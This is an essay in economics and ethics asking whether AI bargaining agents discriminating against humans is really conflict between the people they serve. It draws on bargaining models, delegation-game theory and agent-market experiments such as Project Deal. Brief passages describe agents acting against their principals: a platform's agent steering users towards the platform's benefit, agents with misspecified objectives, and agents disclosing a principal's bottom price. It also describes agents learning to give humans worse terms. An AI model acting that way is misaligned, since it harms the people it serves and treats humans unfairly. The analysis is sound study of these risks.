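# Does AI discrimination against humans reduce to conflict between the people AI agents serve?

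## The objection and the ideas it rests on

AI agents are software systems that carry out tasks with some independence on behalf of a person or an organisation. Some already negotiate and close deals, though imperfectly. They may negotiate with other AI agents or with people bargaining alone, and they could come to give people worse terms than they give each other. That would look like discrimination by AIs against humans. One objection is that it would not be, because every agent acts for a human who gains from the worse terms the other person gets.

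Suppose the owner of a bicycle shop has an AI agent negotiate prices, and would sell a certain refurbished model for anything above €400. Ruth would pay up to €500 for one. She types her own offers, the agent holds out, and she pays €470. Omar, who would also pay up to €500, has his own AI agent negotiate for the same model and gets it for €450. Each sale left €100 for the buyer and seller to split, the difference between the owner's minimum and the buyer's maximum. Ruth kept €30 of it and Omar kept €50.

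The extra €20 that Ruth paid went to the shop owner, so the money passed from one human to another. Neither the shop's agent nor Omar's can keep money, and Omar didn't gain either, because he would have paid the same if Ruth had stayed at home.

An agent's *principal* is the person or organisation it acts for, so the shop owner is one principal and Omar another. Its *counterparts* are the people or other agents it bargains with or chooses between. An *unassisted person*, such as Ruth, bargains without an AI agent.

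### The argument in five steps

Someone who thinks that talk of AI discrimination against humans is confused can build on the observation about the till.

1. AI agents that bargain do so for principals. (A claim of fact.)
2. Whatever such an agent gains in a bargain, its principal gains. (A claim of fact.)
3. A category has a *class interest* only if its members share a stake of their own that outsiders do not share. (A definition.)
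4. So AI agents, as a category, have no class interest. (An inference from 1, 2 and 3.)
5. So any AI bias against humans is only one human principal's advantage over another human. (An inference from 2 and 4.)

Call step 5 *the reduction*.

Work by economists supports the factual steps. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) define AI agents as systems that pursue goals on behalf of principals. They describe demand for these agents as derived demand, since people want an agent to compile price lists for gas grills only because they want a grill at a good price. They also contrast AI agents with human brokers, who work for pay because they value it. An engineer can program an AI agent to pursue money as a means, but such agents "do not derive utility from money itself".

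These are empirical claims, and they can be false. Step 2 holds without exception only for a *faithful delegate*, meaning an agent whose choices its principal would endorse if informed, and whose gains all go to that principal. Shahidi and colleagues expect some agents to fall short of this. A platform that provides its customers with an agent may use it to steer them towards what suits the platform. Step 1 fails for any agent that no one owns.

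But suppose every agent is a faithful delegate. Whether the reduction then follows depends largely on the word "only" in step 5, which combines two claims. The first is that every euro Ruth loses goes to some other human. If this follows at all, it follows from step 2 and has nothing to do with class interests. The second is that AI agents cannot be biased as a class against humans as a class, because they have no class interest. Step 4 is meant to support this second claim, but it needs the unstated premise that one category regularly gets better terms than another only where some common interest of the favoured category explains the pattern.

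That premise is false. A simple bargaining model from 2000 is enough to show why.

### How a class can form without a class interest

The model uses the *Nash demand game*, named after the mathematician John Nash. Two players divide a pie, and each independently names the share he or she wants. If the shares add up to no more than the whole pie, both players get what they named. Otherwise, both get nothing. In a simple version, each player can demand 30, 50 or 70 percent. Two demands of 50 use up the pie exactly, as do demands of 70 and 30. If one player demands 70 and the other 50, both get nothing. If both demand 30, each gets 30 percent and the remaining 40 percent goes to waste.

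An *equilibrium* is a pair of demands from which neither player could gain by switching alone. This game has three: 50 against 50, 70 against 30, and 30 against 70. The rules favour none of them, and a sensible demand depends entirely on what one expects from the other side. Against someone who is going to ask for 70, asking for 30 is the best one can do, however unfair it may be. (Ruth's €30 out of €100 is this outcome.)

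O'Connor (2019), in *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology*, discusses the same game with demands of 3, 5 and 7 out of 10, and reports as a central finding that the even split is more likely to evolve in a population than either uneven one. Some researchers think this partly explains why people care about fair shares.

In *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*, Axtell, Epstein and Young (2000) simulate a whole population playing the game. In each period a computer pairs players at random. Each player remembers what recent opponents demanded, uses the frequencies of those demands to predict what the next opponent will do, and picks the demand with the highest expected payoff. Occasionally a player makes a random demand instead. When all the players look alike, the population tends to settle into one of two conditions. In the first, nearly everyone asks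 for half. In the second, some players ask for 70 and others for 30, bargaining often fails, and players get about a quarter of the pie on average. Even in the second condition no classes form, because individuals keep drifting from one role to the other.

The modellers then tag half the players "dark" and half "light". The tags don't reflect any difference between the players, who all have the same memory and follow the same rule. The only change is that players now remember each opponent's tag along with the demand, and when they meet a dark opponent, they consult only their memories of dark opponents.

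Axtell and colleagues ran this with 50 players of each kind, who remembered 20 encounters and chose at random one time in five. Different random starting points led to different outcomes. In one run, near-even splitting prevailed everywhere after 150 periods. In another, after 225 periods, each group split evenly among its own members, but when a dark player met a light one, the dark player mostly asked for 70 and the light player for 30. This pattern sustains itself because light players have learned that dark players ask for a lot, and dark players have learned that light players give way, so each group's behaviour is its best reply to the other's. In a third run, the light players also quarrelled among themselves while the dark ones split evenly with each other. Axtell and colleagues remark that even here "every individual is behaving rationally".

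Given unlimited time and only rare random demands, the model tends towards equal shares both within and between the groups. But this can take a very long time. Even in small populations, with ten players of each kind and a memory of ten, a switch from the class pattern to equality was so rare that Axtell and colleagues did not try to measure how long it takes.

No player in this model cares about a group. A dark player gains nothing when another dark player does well, and would take 70 from him if he could be relied on to ask for 30. The runs produce a *class convention*, a stable pattern in which members of one category regularly get more than members of another when the two bargain. The convention requires a visible label, memories sorted by label, and players who each try to do well in their current bargain, but it does not require a class interest.

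The mechanism works the same way even though AI agents, unlike Axtell's players, have no individual stakes. The shop's agent bargains on its owner's behalf. If it seeks the best price it can expect from each counterpart, given what earlier counterparts of that kind accepted, it acts just as a selfish dark player does. So AI agents can be party to a class convention against humans even if step 4 is true.

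In *Persistence of discrimination*, Weisbuch (2018) rebuilt Axtell and colleagues' model with agents that keep a running average of their past profits from each demand and favour the demand that has earned the most. He again found a state in which one tagged group always asks for 70 and the other always asks for 30. This state is a true equilibrium in his model, whereas Axtell and colleagues had found a long-lived phase. But populations reached it only from starting positions that already leaned that way, never from unbiased random ones. On his account, bargaining with memory reinforces and entrenches discrimination, but something else has to start it.

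An initial imbalance between AI agents and humans is easy to imagine. Shahidi and colleagues point out that delay uses up a person's time and attention but uses only computing power for an agent, so an agent can start negotiating earlier and continue longer (their example is starting in January 2026 on a rental for summer 2027). If tired people concede sooner, the early records will contain many cases of humans settling for less, and agents that consult those records will ask the next human for more, even if that person isn't tired. This conjecture combines ideas from two papers, neither of which tests it.

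The other paper, Chen's (2026) *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, examines whether language models behave at all like Axtell's players. Chen put language-model agents into small societies, usually of eight, and gave them arbitrary team names such as Blue and Gold. The agents played ten rounds of sharing out points, and then each made a series of one-off decisions about how to divide ten points between a member of its own team and a member of the other. Chen measured favouritism as the difference between what the two received. When the agent could not keep points for itself, the team name alone typically produced a gap of 6 to 9 points. When it could, that gap fell to about 2, and the history of play became the main influence. History added roughly 3.5 to 8 points on eleven of fifteen OpenAI models, and its effect extended to strangers with the same team name. Using scripted histories, Chen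 traced this effect to how the teams had treated each other. Agents that had seen teams treat each other equally showed almost no favouritism, while agents that had seen their own team favour the other side gave more to the other team's member than to their own, on all fifteen models.

The resemblance to tags plus memory is close, and the deciding agent had nothing to gain from favouring either candidate. There are reasons for caution, though. The newest models mostly favoured neither team. After live play, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 also divided them about evenly. Astra did respond strongly, however, when Chen gave it a scripted history of teams that favoured their own members. On some of the smaller models, a plainer wording of the prompt removed the effect of the history. Eleven of the fifteen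 models also gave an individual's own record more weight than the team's, which would help a known customer more than somebody who buys one bicycle in ten years. The experiment also differed from haggling between humans and AIs, since the models shared out points between team members and the groups were Blue and Gold.

### What the defender can still say

A defender of the reduction can grant all of this and again point to who gets the money. In Axtell's model the dark players keep the 70 percent themselves, whereas the agent in the bicycle shop keeps nothing. Perhaps a class convention does form, but it divides people who have agents working for them from people who do not. Once a convention is established, everyone on the favoured side has an interest in making it last, and here that interest also belongs to the owners.

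This seems right about the money, as long as the agents are faithful delegates. What it proves depends on how strong a claim the defender is making. On a strong reading of the reduction, some people drive harder bargains than others and now do it with software, so there is no distinct problem to explain or fix. On a weak reading, there is a problem, and it is inequality between people.

The reply does not support the strong reading, because ordinary discrimination also moves value from one human to another. Axtell and colleagues' examples of discriminatory norms are property passing to the eldest son, and women or Black workers being paid less than others for the same job. All the gains and losses in these cases fall on humans, but it would be odd to conclude that nothing is wrong or that sex and race are irrelevant.

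The weak reading is much better supported, and a literature has developed around it. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Inequality*, describe the disparities in power and outcomes that may follow when people differ in whether they can use agents, how good those agents are, and how many they can run at once. They think this differs from older gaps in access to technology because agents act as delegates and compete with one another directly. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) cites some early evidence that the less capable agent in a negotiation predictably loses, but leaves open whether the resulting inequality is more troubling than existing kinds. The remedies it reports include a basic agent service for everybody and credentials that would let agents deal only with others of similar ability.

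All of this concerns what a person's agent can do. A convention that attaches to the label would be different, because Ruth could be as good a negotiator as any software and still pay €470. Lending her an agent would in a sense solve her problem, but only by taking the human out of the bargain. Sharp and colleagues note that some people go without agents by choice, for ethical or practical reasons. For them, the weak reading's main remedy amounts to advice to stop bargaining in person. So in any actual case, it matters a good deal whether the disadvantage comes from a difference in ability or from the label.

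### Three tests

If the reduction holds, the gain from an agent's bias goes to the agent's principal. But it might go to a *hidden principal*, a developer, platform or advertiser whose interests steer an agent that appears to serve its user, or to nobody. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies situations in which several people each hand a decision to a machine and the machines then meet. In its opening example, two self-driving cars choose between the autobahn and a beach road. A car scores 6 for the autobahn and 2 for the beach, less 3 if both take the autobahn and less 2 if both take the beach. Suppose these scores match the passengers' preferences exactly. The autobahn scores higher whatever the other car does, so both cars take it and each passenger gets 3, for a total of 6. One car on each road would have given a total of 8. Sourbut and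 colleagues prove that this shortfall can grow without limit even when every agent is perfectly competent and perfectly aligned with its principal. Bias in bargaining can also leave both sides with nothing. If the shop's agent has learned to hold out for 70 from humans and Ruth will not go below 50, there is no sale. No human gets any of the €100 they might have shared, so the bias has not moved value from one human to another.

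*Did the principal choose the treatment, or would the principal endorse it if informed?* Explicit choice will be rare. As Shahidi and colleagues observe, a principal cannot spell out in advance every case an agent may meet, and the shop owner has probably never thought about whether humans should pay more. The test therefore depends mostly on whether the owner would endorse the treatment, and the owner's profit is poor evidence of that. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) examines what people think is proper when a language model acts for them in two standard games. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum and the other must accept the division. In the ultimatum game, the other player can refuse, and then both get nothing. People judged that a model which makes the first move or decides alone should be neither ungenerous nor too generous, though they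 did not object to a model in the responding role that enforced fairness. An owner with similar views might be embarrassed to learn about Ruth, though people may hold such views less firmly when their own money is at stake. If the owner would reject the treatment, the €20 is still the owner's gain, but the agent was not acting as a faithful delegate when it earned the money.

*Does the pattern follow the owner or the AI label when owners are swapped?* One test is to give Ruth the agent that Omar used and have Omar type his own offers. If Omar still pays €450 and Ruth still pays €470, the difference comes from the two people, perhaps because the shop knows Omar as a regular, and the reduction describes the case well. If the prices switch, the advantage comes from using the agent, and either its skill or its AI label could explain it. Sending Ruth's own offers, word for word, under an AI agent's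 name would separate the two. If she still pays €470, skill was the more likely cause and the weak reading's diagnosis is right. If she pays €450, the label made the difference. A similar test has the selling agent work for a different shop. If people still pay more than AI agents there, the first owner's wishes do not explain the pattern. The extra €20 still goes to a human each time, but Ruth pays it in either shop because she is human.

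## A bargaining example with numbers

Ruth's bicycle was a single sale. To follow the gains across many sales, take the demand game again, in O'Connor's version with 10 units and demands of 3, 5 or 7. A party's own payoff is:

| Own demand | Other side demands 3 | Other side demands 5 | Other side demands 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

In this example, one party is a faithful delegate and the other is an unassisted person. Each knows which kind it is facing and makes the demand with the highest average payoff, given what that kind usually demands.

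### When the uneven split sustains itself

Suppose a share *p* of people demand 3 from delegates and the rest demand 5. A delegate that demands 5 gets 5 from everyone. A delegate that demands 7 gets 7 from the people who demand 3 and nothing from the rest, so it averages 7*p*. Demanding 7 is therefore better when *p* is more than 5/7 (about 71 percent).

A person faces delegates who demand either 5 or 7, with a share *q* demanding 7. Asking for 3 always gets the person 3, while asking for 5 succeeds only with delegates who demand 5, for an average of 5(1 − *q*). Asking for 3 is therefore better on average when more than 2/5 of delegates demand 7.

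If both conditions hold, more delegates switch to 7 and more people switch to 3, until every such meeting ends 7 to 3. If neither holds, the same process ends in equal splits. If only one holds, the outcome depends on which side adjusts faster.

The two thresholds are far apart because the two sides risk different amounts. A delegate that moves from 5 to 7 risks a certain 5 to win 2 more, so it needs good evidence that people give way. A person who drops from 5 to 3 gives up 2 to avoid ending up with nothing, which is sensible once two in five delegates are tough.

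The uneven split is hard to escape. When all delegates demand 7, a person who holds out for 5 gets 0 instead of 3. Among 80 unassisted people, 23 would have to hold out together before delegates did better by going back to 5. Each person holding out would lose 3 units per meeting until the delegates switched and gain only 2 per meeting afterward, so recovering the losses from ten meetings would take another fifteen.

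Some people would probably refuse anyway. O'Connor notes that people in ultimatum-game experiments turn down offers that are too low, even though they lose money by doing so, though the details vary between cultures.

### Where the money goes

In a hypothetical town of 100 people, 20 each own an AI delegate. Each delegate bargains once with each of the 80 non-owners, and all 1,600 meetings end with 7 units for the owner and 3 for the non-owner. An equal split would have given each side 5, so each meeting moves 2 units from a non-owner to an owner. Compared with equal splits, every owner finishes 160 units ahead and every non-owner 40 behind. The owners' total gain and the non-owners' total loss are both 3,200 units, and the delegates keep nothing. The reduction to conflict between people therefore accounts exactly for who gains and loses money in this example.

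But it is exactly right only because every non-owner gives way. If a fifth of them hold out for 5, delegates still do best by demanding 7, since they average 5.6 per meeting, more than the 5 they would get from an equal split. The non-owners now average 2.4. Compared with equal splits, the owner's side gains 0.6 per meeting and the non-owners lose 2.6. The difference of 2 units is lost in failed deals, so more than three quarters of what the non-owners lose goes to no human. A faithful delegate will keep demanding 7 anyway, because its owner still gains.

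Ownership can also change while the convention stays the same. Suppose all 100 people have a delegate and use it now and then. If each person has the delegate in half of their meetings between a delegate and a person, they gain 2 as often as they lose 2, and the transfers cancel. People who bargain in person still regularly get 3 while the AI agents they face take 7. One person still gains at another's expense in each of these meetings, but over a year the pattern gives nobody a lasting advantage over anybody else.

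That arrangement probably wouldn't last, though. Someone who bargains in person gets 5 units against another person and 3 against a delegate. Someone who uses a delegate gets 7 against a person and 5 against another delegate. The delegate adds 2 units in either case, so everyone has a reason to use one in every meeting if the fee is below 2 units. Once everyone does, each party gets 5, as they did before anyone had a delegate, but now also pays the fee. A sole provider could charge each party just under 2 units per meeting, leaving each with a little over 3 and collecting nearly 4 of every 10 units. Nobody could do better by giving up their delegate alone, because they would then get only 3.

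In this case the human who profits from the delegates' hard line is the provider, who took part in none of the bargains. Competition between providers would push the fee down towards cost. No delegate ever has to take 7 from a person, because the prospect of it is enough to keep everyone paying the fee.

Choosing an agent is therefore itself a game, a point central to Madmon and Tennenholtz's argument in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*. In their opening example, two owners pick agents for contract bargaining. Each can use a strong, costly model or a cheap one, and the second owner can add a market-price tool that increases his bargaining power. Whatever the other does, each owner does best with the cheap model, and the second does best by adding the tool. They end up with 3.90 each, although strong models without the tool would have given them 3.91 and 4.23.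 Banning the tool raises their combined payoff from 7.80 to 8.47 but leaves the second owner slightly worse off, at 3.85. Madmon and Tennenholtz acknowledge that they invented the figures to show the structure.

### When two delegates both demand 7

So far, delegates have split evenly with each other, which depends on their recognising each other. Suppose instead that they cannot tell whom they are facing, so they demand 7 from everyone because that works on people. When two delegates meet, both owners then get nothing.

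Whether this hurts owners overall depends on how many there are. Suppose each of the 100 people meets every other person once, so that equal splits would give everyone 495 units. With 20 owners, a delegate gets 7 units from each of the 80 non-owners and nothing from the other 19 delegates. Its total is 560, well above the equal-split amount. With 30 owners, it gets 7 units from each of only 70 non-owners, for a total of 490. Owners are then worse off than under equal splits, and non-owners, who get 435, do even worse.

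So every human in the town has lost. Yet no delegate could do better for its owner by switching to 5 alone, because that would bring in only 350 from people who have learned to ask delegates for 3. Strictly speaking, these delegates don't discriminate, since they make the same demand of everyone. But that demand works only because unassisted people give way, and no human benefits from it.

### An agent that overrates AI-written offers

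All of these delegates were faithful. Now take an agent that chooses between two offers for a buyer. A person wrote one of them, and it is worth 10 units to the buyer. Another firm's AI agent wrote the second, which is worth 9. The buyer's agent credits AI-written offers with 2 extra units, so it scores them 10 and 11 and picks the worse one. This is a *misspecified objective*, a goal built into an agent that differs from what its principal wants. (Researchers have measured leanings towards AI-written offers in real models.)

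The buyer loses 1 unit. If either seller would have made a profit of 4 on the sale, the human seller loses 4 and the owner of the other firm gains 4. In total, humans lose 1.

A defender of the reduction can still point to a human who gained at other humans' expense, but that human owns the *other* agent, and the buyer, whom the biased agent serves, is one of the losers. The buyer can lose even more, because a firm that knows about the extra credit can cut its offer to just above 8 and still win, unless a second firm with an AI agent outbids it.

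If nobody owns the selling agent, its profit of 4 reaches no human, while the buyer loses 1 and the human seller loses 4. The agent may spend some of its income on computing power, but only the provider's profit margin would count as a human gain, because the rest covers the cost of what it supplies. The reduction fails in this case because no human gain matches the human losses, and this is true whether or not an AI agent can benefit from anything.

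A more ordinary failure comes from agents that are too obliging. *Loyal Agents* (2026) points out that when a seller asks how flexible a buyer is on price, a candid and informative answer can help the seller and weaken the buyer's position. In the demand game, a delegate that admits its principal would settle for 3 will probably get 3, which moves 2 units from the principal to the counterpart. The counterpart may well be a person without an agent, so this kind of disloyalty can favour humans.

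*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) proposes a standard that suits all these cases: whether an agent advances its principal's economic interests. It uses game theory to detect when the agent creates value, hands value to the counterparty, or destroys value by delaying or by accepting a deal worse than none. It also notes that automation lets firms bargain with suppliers they could never afford to negotiate with one by one. A systematic error would recur across all of those deals, so the buyer's loss of one unit could grow to thousands.

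### Agents tougher than their owners

An owner can gain from having an agent whose goals differ from their own, so a difference in goals does not by itself show that the reduction fails.

Schelling's classic *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) argues that the power to constrain an opponent may depend on the power to bind oneself. In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000 for it, and he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. With the forfeit, any higher price would cost him more than the house is worth to him. A seller who knows this can either accept $16,000 or keep the house.

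An agent can serve the same purpose as the bet, and Schelling describes two ways. The principal can give the agent instructions that are hard or impossible to change, and let the other side see this. Or the principal can use an agent with its own incentives. A motorist's threat to sue over an accident is not very convincing, but an insurance company's is, because the company has a reputation to protect in later cases.

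In the demand game, an owner who bargains in person would rather have 5 than nothing, and a counterpart who knows this can hold out for 5. So the owner appoints an agent built to treat any deal below 7 as worse than no deal. That ranking doesn't match the owner's own preferences, since he would accept 5. But if the counterpart can see the agent's ranking, the counterpart's best demand is 3, and the owner gets 7. The owner would endorse the appointment and keeps all the gains, so the agent is still a faithful delegate in the relevant sense. But he endorses the agent's policy, not each refusal. If the agent turned down 5, the owner would want to overrule it, and if he could do so, the threat to refuse would not have been credible.

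This limits how well the tactic works with software. An owner who can rewrite an agent's instructions in a few seconds hasn't bound himself to anything. The counterpart would need some reason to think the owner can't or won't step in.

Schelling also imagines a society where only some people belong to a cult whose members treat the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. If everyone knows who belongs, the members have an advantage because only they can make a final offer. AI agents might gain the same advantage. If people believed that software never backs down, they would have reason to give way to anything labeled as AI, however well they bargained themselves. Weisbuch found that something has to start a discriminatory convention before memory can entrench it, and a belief like this one could start it. I know of no reason the belief would have to be true, at least at first.

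When both sides appoint such agents, neither agent can back down, and both owners get nothing. An owner who learns that the other side's agent is already committed to 7 does better with a flexible agent, getting 3 instead of 0.

John Vickers brought the idea into the economics of firms in 1985, and Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, worked out what happens when two competing firms both use it. In their model, each firm's owner wants only profit but pays a manager according to a mixture of profit and sales. The managers know each other's incentives. When the firms compete by choosing how much to produce, each owner rewards sales as well as profit. The manager then produces more, and the rival's manager responds by producing less.

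Suppose the firms have equal costs and each earns a profit of 100 when both managers pursue only profit. The equations in the paper imply that if only one owner adopts the sales incentive that both would adopt in equilibrium, that owner earns 112 and the rival earns 64. If both adopt it, each earns 72. Each owner has followed a sensible policy, yet both are worse off, while their customers gain from lower prices. When the firms compete on price instead, Fershtman and Judd find that owners pay managers to hold sales down and prices up, so both firms earn more and customers are worse off.

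The managers in this model pursue goals that their owners do not share, but the gains and losses still fall on owners and customers, so the reduction to conflict between people still holds.

An owner can even gain from an agent that nobody uses. *The Poisoned Apple Effect* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) builds its cases from simulated games between 13 language models. In one case, a regulator chooses market rules to make the payoffs of two owners, Alice and Bob, as equal as possible. Alice starts with 0.49 and Bob with 0.50. Alice then releases a new model. Under the existing rules she would use it and the payoffs would become less equal, so the regulator changes the rules. Neither owner uses the new model under the new rules, but Alice gets 0.52 and Bob gets 0.46. This seems to be purely a conflict between Alice and Bob.

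Real owners might not choose tough agents. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, reports that people have acted more fairly in bargaining games when they acted through a programmed agent. One explanation it gives is that choosing in advance commits people, so they cannot change course on impulse during the game. The review also reports studies in which delegation led people to behave more selfishly and even cheat.

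### Disloyal agents and failures to cooperate

The losses in these examples have different causes, and Sourbut and colleagues offer a way to tell them apart. A *control* failure occurs when an agent does not act as its principal wants. The agent may have different goals from its principal, like a car that takes the autobahn when its passenger wanted the sea view, or it may pursue the right goal badly, like a car that miscalculates the route. A *cooperation* failure occurs when agents work badly together, even if each serves its own principal well. The cause may again be conflicting goals or a lack of ability, such as being unable to plan or communicate with each other.

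Sourbut and colleagues score each of these four factors from 0 to 1 and show that any one of them can vary while the other three stay fixed. Their main theorem sets an upper limit on the gap between what the principals get in total and the most they could have got. One part of this limit grows as agents' preferences diverge from their principals', another with agents' mistakes, and a third as agents fail to cooperate. A remaining part covers cases where the agents' scales give some people's interests more weight than the principals' own scales would. Because the theorem gives only an upper limit, it doesn't show exactly how much of an actual loss came from each cause.

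In the example of the two offers, the buyer misses out on a unit because of a control failure, which removing the 2-unit credit would fix. The town with 30 owners has a cooperation failure. Its delegates are already loyal, and each is doing the best it can for its owner given what the others do, so making them more loyal would not recover any of the loss. They would need to be able to recognise each other and to expect an even split when they do. The race to buy delegates at a fee is also a cooperation failure, but among the owners, who are all making a sensible choice.

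For judging bias, the framework has a large blind spot. It measures what principals get in total, and a 7-to-3 split adds up to 10 just as a 5-to-5 split does. The 3,200 units that moved from non-owners to owners in the first version of the town would not register as a loss at all. If agents share their principals' preferences exactly, make no mistakes and cooperate as well as possible, that guarantees only that no principal could gain without another losing, which is true of 7 to 3. (The fourth score, for how far the agents' preferences agree with each other, cannot be perfect while each side wants the larger share.)

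Strategic delegation raises a different problem. The alignment score compares an agent's preferences with its principal's, so Schelling's stubborn agent would score badly while making its owner richer. Sourbut and colleagues say they do not focus on how principals respond to each other's choice of agents. In their model, every principal has exactly one agent, and only the agents act. The model could include an unassisted person by treating her as her own perfectly loyal agent, but an unowned agent doesn't fit because it has no principal whose preferences could be compared with its own.

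## Project Deal: agents trading for their owners

The case for this reduction should be strongest in a market where every buyer and seller is a known person with an agent. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes such a market, which the company ran for a week in December 2025 among employees in its San Francisco office. It worked like classified ads, and the goods were the employees' own belongings, including a snowboard, a broken folding bike and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls.

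Anthropic recruited 69 volunteers and gave each of them $100, adding what they earned from sales and subtracting what they spent. Claude, the company's language model, interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The answers went into the agent's instructions. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the office's chat service, without going back to their owners for approval. (One owner, Rowan, asked for an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy, and got one.)

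Four copies of the market ran at the same time, with the same people. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most advanced model. In the other two, each person's agent had a 50% chance of running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead. Participants did not know that the models varied, and they did not learn which market's deals would count until they had filled in a survey. The deals that counted were from one of the all-Opus markets, where the agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

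So everyone whose deals counted had an equally strong model. The losses described below are what the owners of Haiku agents would have suffered if Anthropic had honoured the deals from a mixed market instead.

### What a better agent was worth

In the mixed markets, people with Opus closed about two more deals each than people with Haiku, and got better prices. Anthropic compared 161 items that sold in at least two of the four markets, and estimated that an Opus agent got $2.68 more for the same item when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. These differences are sizeable, since the median price was $12. In an extreme case, Rowan's agent bought the folding bike from the agent of a colleague, Celine, for $65 when Opus was selling and for $38 when Haiku was.

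Because the agents picked their own deals, the price estimates may overstate how much better Opus haggled if it was also better at finding good opportunities. Opus sellers were also about seven percentage points more likely to sell a given item, but that difference was not statistically significant.

The owners hardly noticed any of this. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Twenty-eight owners had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. After seeing the results of all four markets, 17 of them ranked their Opus results higher and 11 ranked their Haiku results higher, a split that chance could easily produce. The owners may have cared more about which items they got than about a few dollars' difference in price.

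### Applying the three tests

The $27 difference between the two bike prices either goes to Celine or stays with Rowan, and no agent keeps any of it. The closest thing to an exception came when an employee named Mikaela told her agent that it could spend up to $5 on a gift for itself. It chose ping-pong balls, which Anthropic now keeps in the office on Claude's behalf, but Mikaela's money went to the colleague who sold them. So only people gained or lost anything, unless Claude can enjoy owning the balls.

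*Did the owners choose the treatment, or would they endorse it?* This is less clear. Owners chose their agent's manner but not its model, and the manner made little difference. Owners who told their agents to be aggressive ("negotiate hard and lowball at first", in one case) sold items for about $6 more, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had set, and they paid no less for what they bought. Another owner, Mark, wanted his coworkers to think of him as nice and "not a haggler". If a strong model got him a few extra dollars from one of those coworkers, he might not have approved. Participants reported being broadly satisfied with their agents, but they did so before they knew which model had represented them, so this falls a little short of informed endorsement.

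In Project Deal, the advantage followed the model rather than the owner or the AI label. The same people had different models in different markets, and on average they did better when they had the better model. The AI label cannot explain this, because every party to every deal was an AI agent. This fits the weak reading of the reduction, in which the problem is inequality between people. Here, that inequality comes from differences in their agents' ability.

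The case has limits. The participants were colleagues who had volunteered, and Anthropic did not try to make the market competitive. Both models came from one developer, but differences in skill between agents are not unique to Claude. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a separate study of consumer markets that also found large ones. Most importantly for the reduction, every participant bargained through an agent, so the results leave open how the same agents would have treated someone like Ruth.

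### How much depends on the owner

In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra found that owners do much more to affect their agents' success than pick or pay for the model.

Each participant wrote a playbook for an agent buying a used Toyota Camry and another for an agent selling it, and could test them in simulated negotiations as often as they liked. The seller could trade the car in elsewhere for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so the agents had $4,000 to divide. If they failed to agree, neither side got any of it. Each participant's bonus depended on their average result in the two roles, so everyone had the same goal and differences in taste should not have affected the results.

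Results varied at least as much when agents negotiated over a car as when people negotiated over the same car themselves. Imas and colleagues then paired each agent with many counterparts and found that its results varied with who had written its instructions. The writers' characteristics, such as gender and personality, explained about 17 percent of the variation, even though the agents had no information about them. Some of these effects ran in the opposite direction from those in human bargaining. Someone who negotiates well in person is therefore not necessarily good at instructing an agent to negotiate. Imas and colleagues call the skill of instructing agents "machine fluency" and expect it to become a new source of inequality.

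This helps the reduction. Swapping counterparts is close to the test proposed for Ruth and Omar, and the advantage stayed with the human author.

But the two experiments had different results on what gives an owner the advantage. In Project Deal, the model mattered and the bargaining style in the instructions hardly did, while Imas and colleagues found that better models made little difference. Anthropic acknowledges the tension, and its follow-up, *Project Swap* (2026), supports the Project Deal result. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and sent an agent to trade it for one they would enjoy. Anthropic then re-ran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the model again affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

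One likely reason is that Imas and colleagues' participants wrote their agents' instructions themselves. They composed a whole strategy and could revise it after seeing how it performed. Anthropic's participants had a short chat with Claude, which leaves less room for one person's skill to show. Either way, the advantage belongs to an owner, so the discrimination still reduces to conflict between the people the agents serve. Someone who wants to close the gap still needs to know which explanation applies, because a better model doesn't help much if the instructions are badly written.

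### Bargaining by hand among other people's agents

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that comes closer to Ruth's situation. In it, 243 people played a trading game in groups of three. Each player held chips of several colours, and on each turn one player proposed a swap. The chips were worth different amounts to different players, so a swap could make both sides richer.

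Each group played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same Google model. An *advisor* suggested a move that the player could change. A *coach* commented on a move the player had already drafted. A *delegate* made the move itself, and the player could not veto it. Players could also ignore the help and make their own moves.

Groups with access to delegates did best, capturing about 8 percentage points more of the maximum possible gain than groups without AI, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The advisor and the coach made no detectable difference, apparently because people kept changing or ignoring the model's proposals. When players changed the advisor's offers, they made the trade smaller more often than larger.

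People in the delegate games who made all their own offers earned about 22 percent more than players in the all-human groups, and slightly more than the people who used delegates in the same games. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the delegates made better offers available to everyone. If so, an agent working for one person can make an unassisted counterpart better off, which leaves no loss to explain as a conflict between the two people.

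However, the 22 percent figure was also not statistically significant after the same correction, and some of it probably reflects who chose to play by hand, since good bargainers may have seen less need for a delegate. Zhu and colleagues point out that people who played by hand in the advisor games gained nothing, even though those games had about as many successful AI-assisted offers.

The comparison group came from an earlier experiment in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), where humans played only humans and models played only models. GPT-4o, an older model, achieved about the same total as people did, but it made generous offers that other copies accepted, while people proposed swaps that looked fair and were refused more often. The similar totals therefore give little indication of who would gain more if people and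 models played each other.

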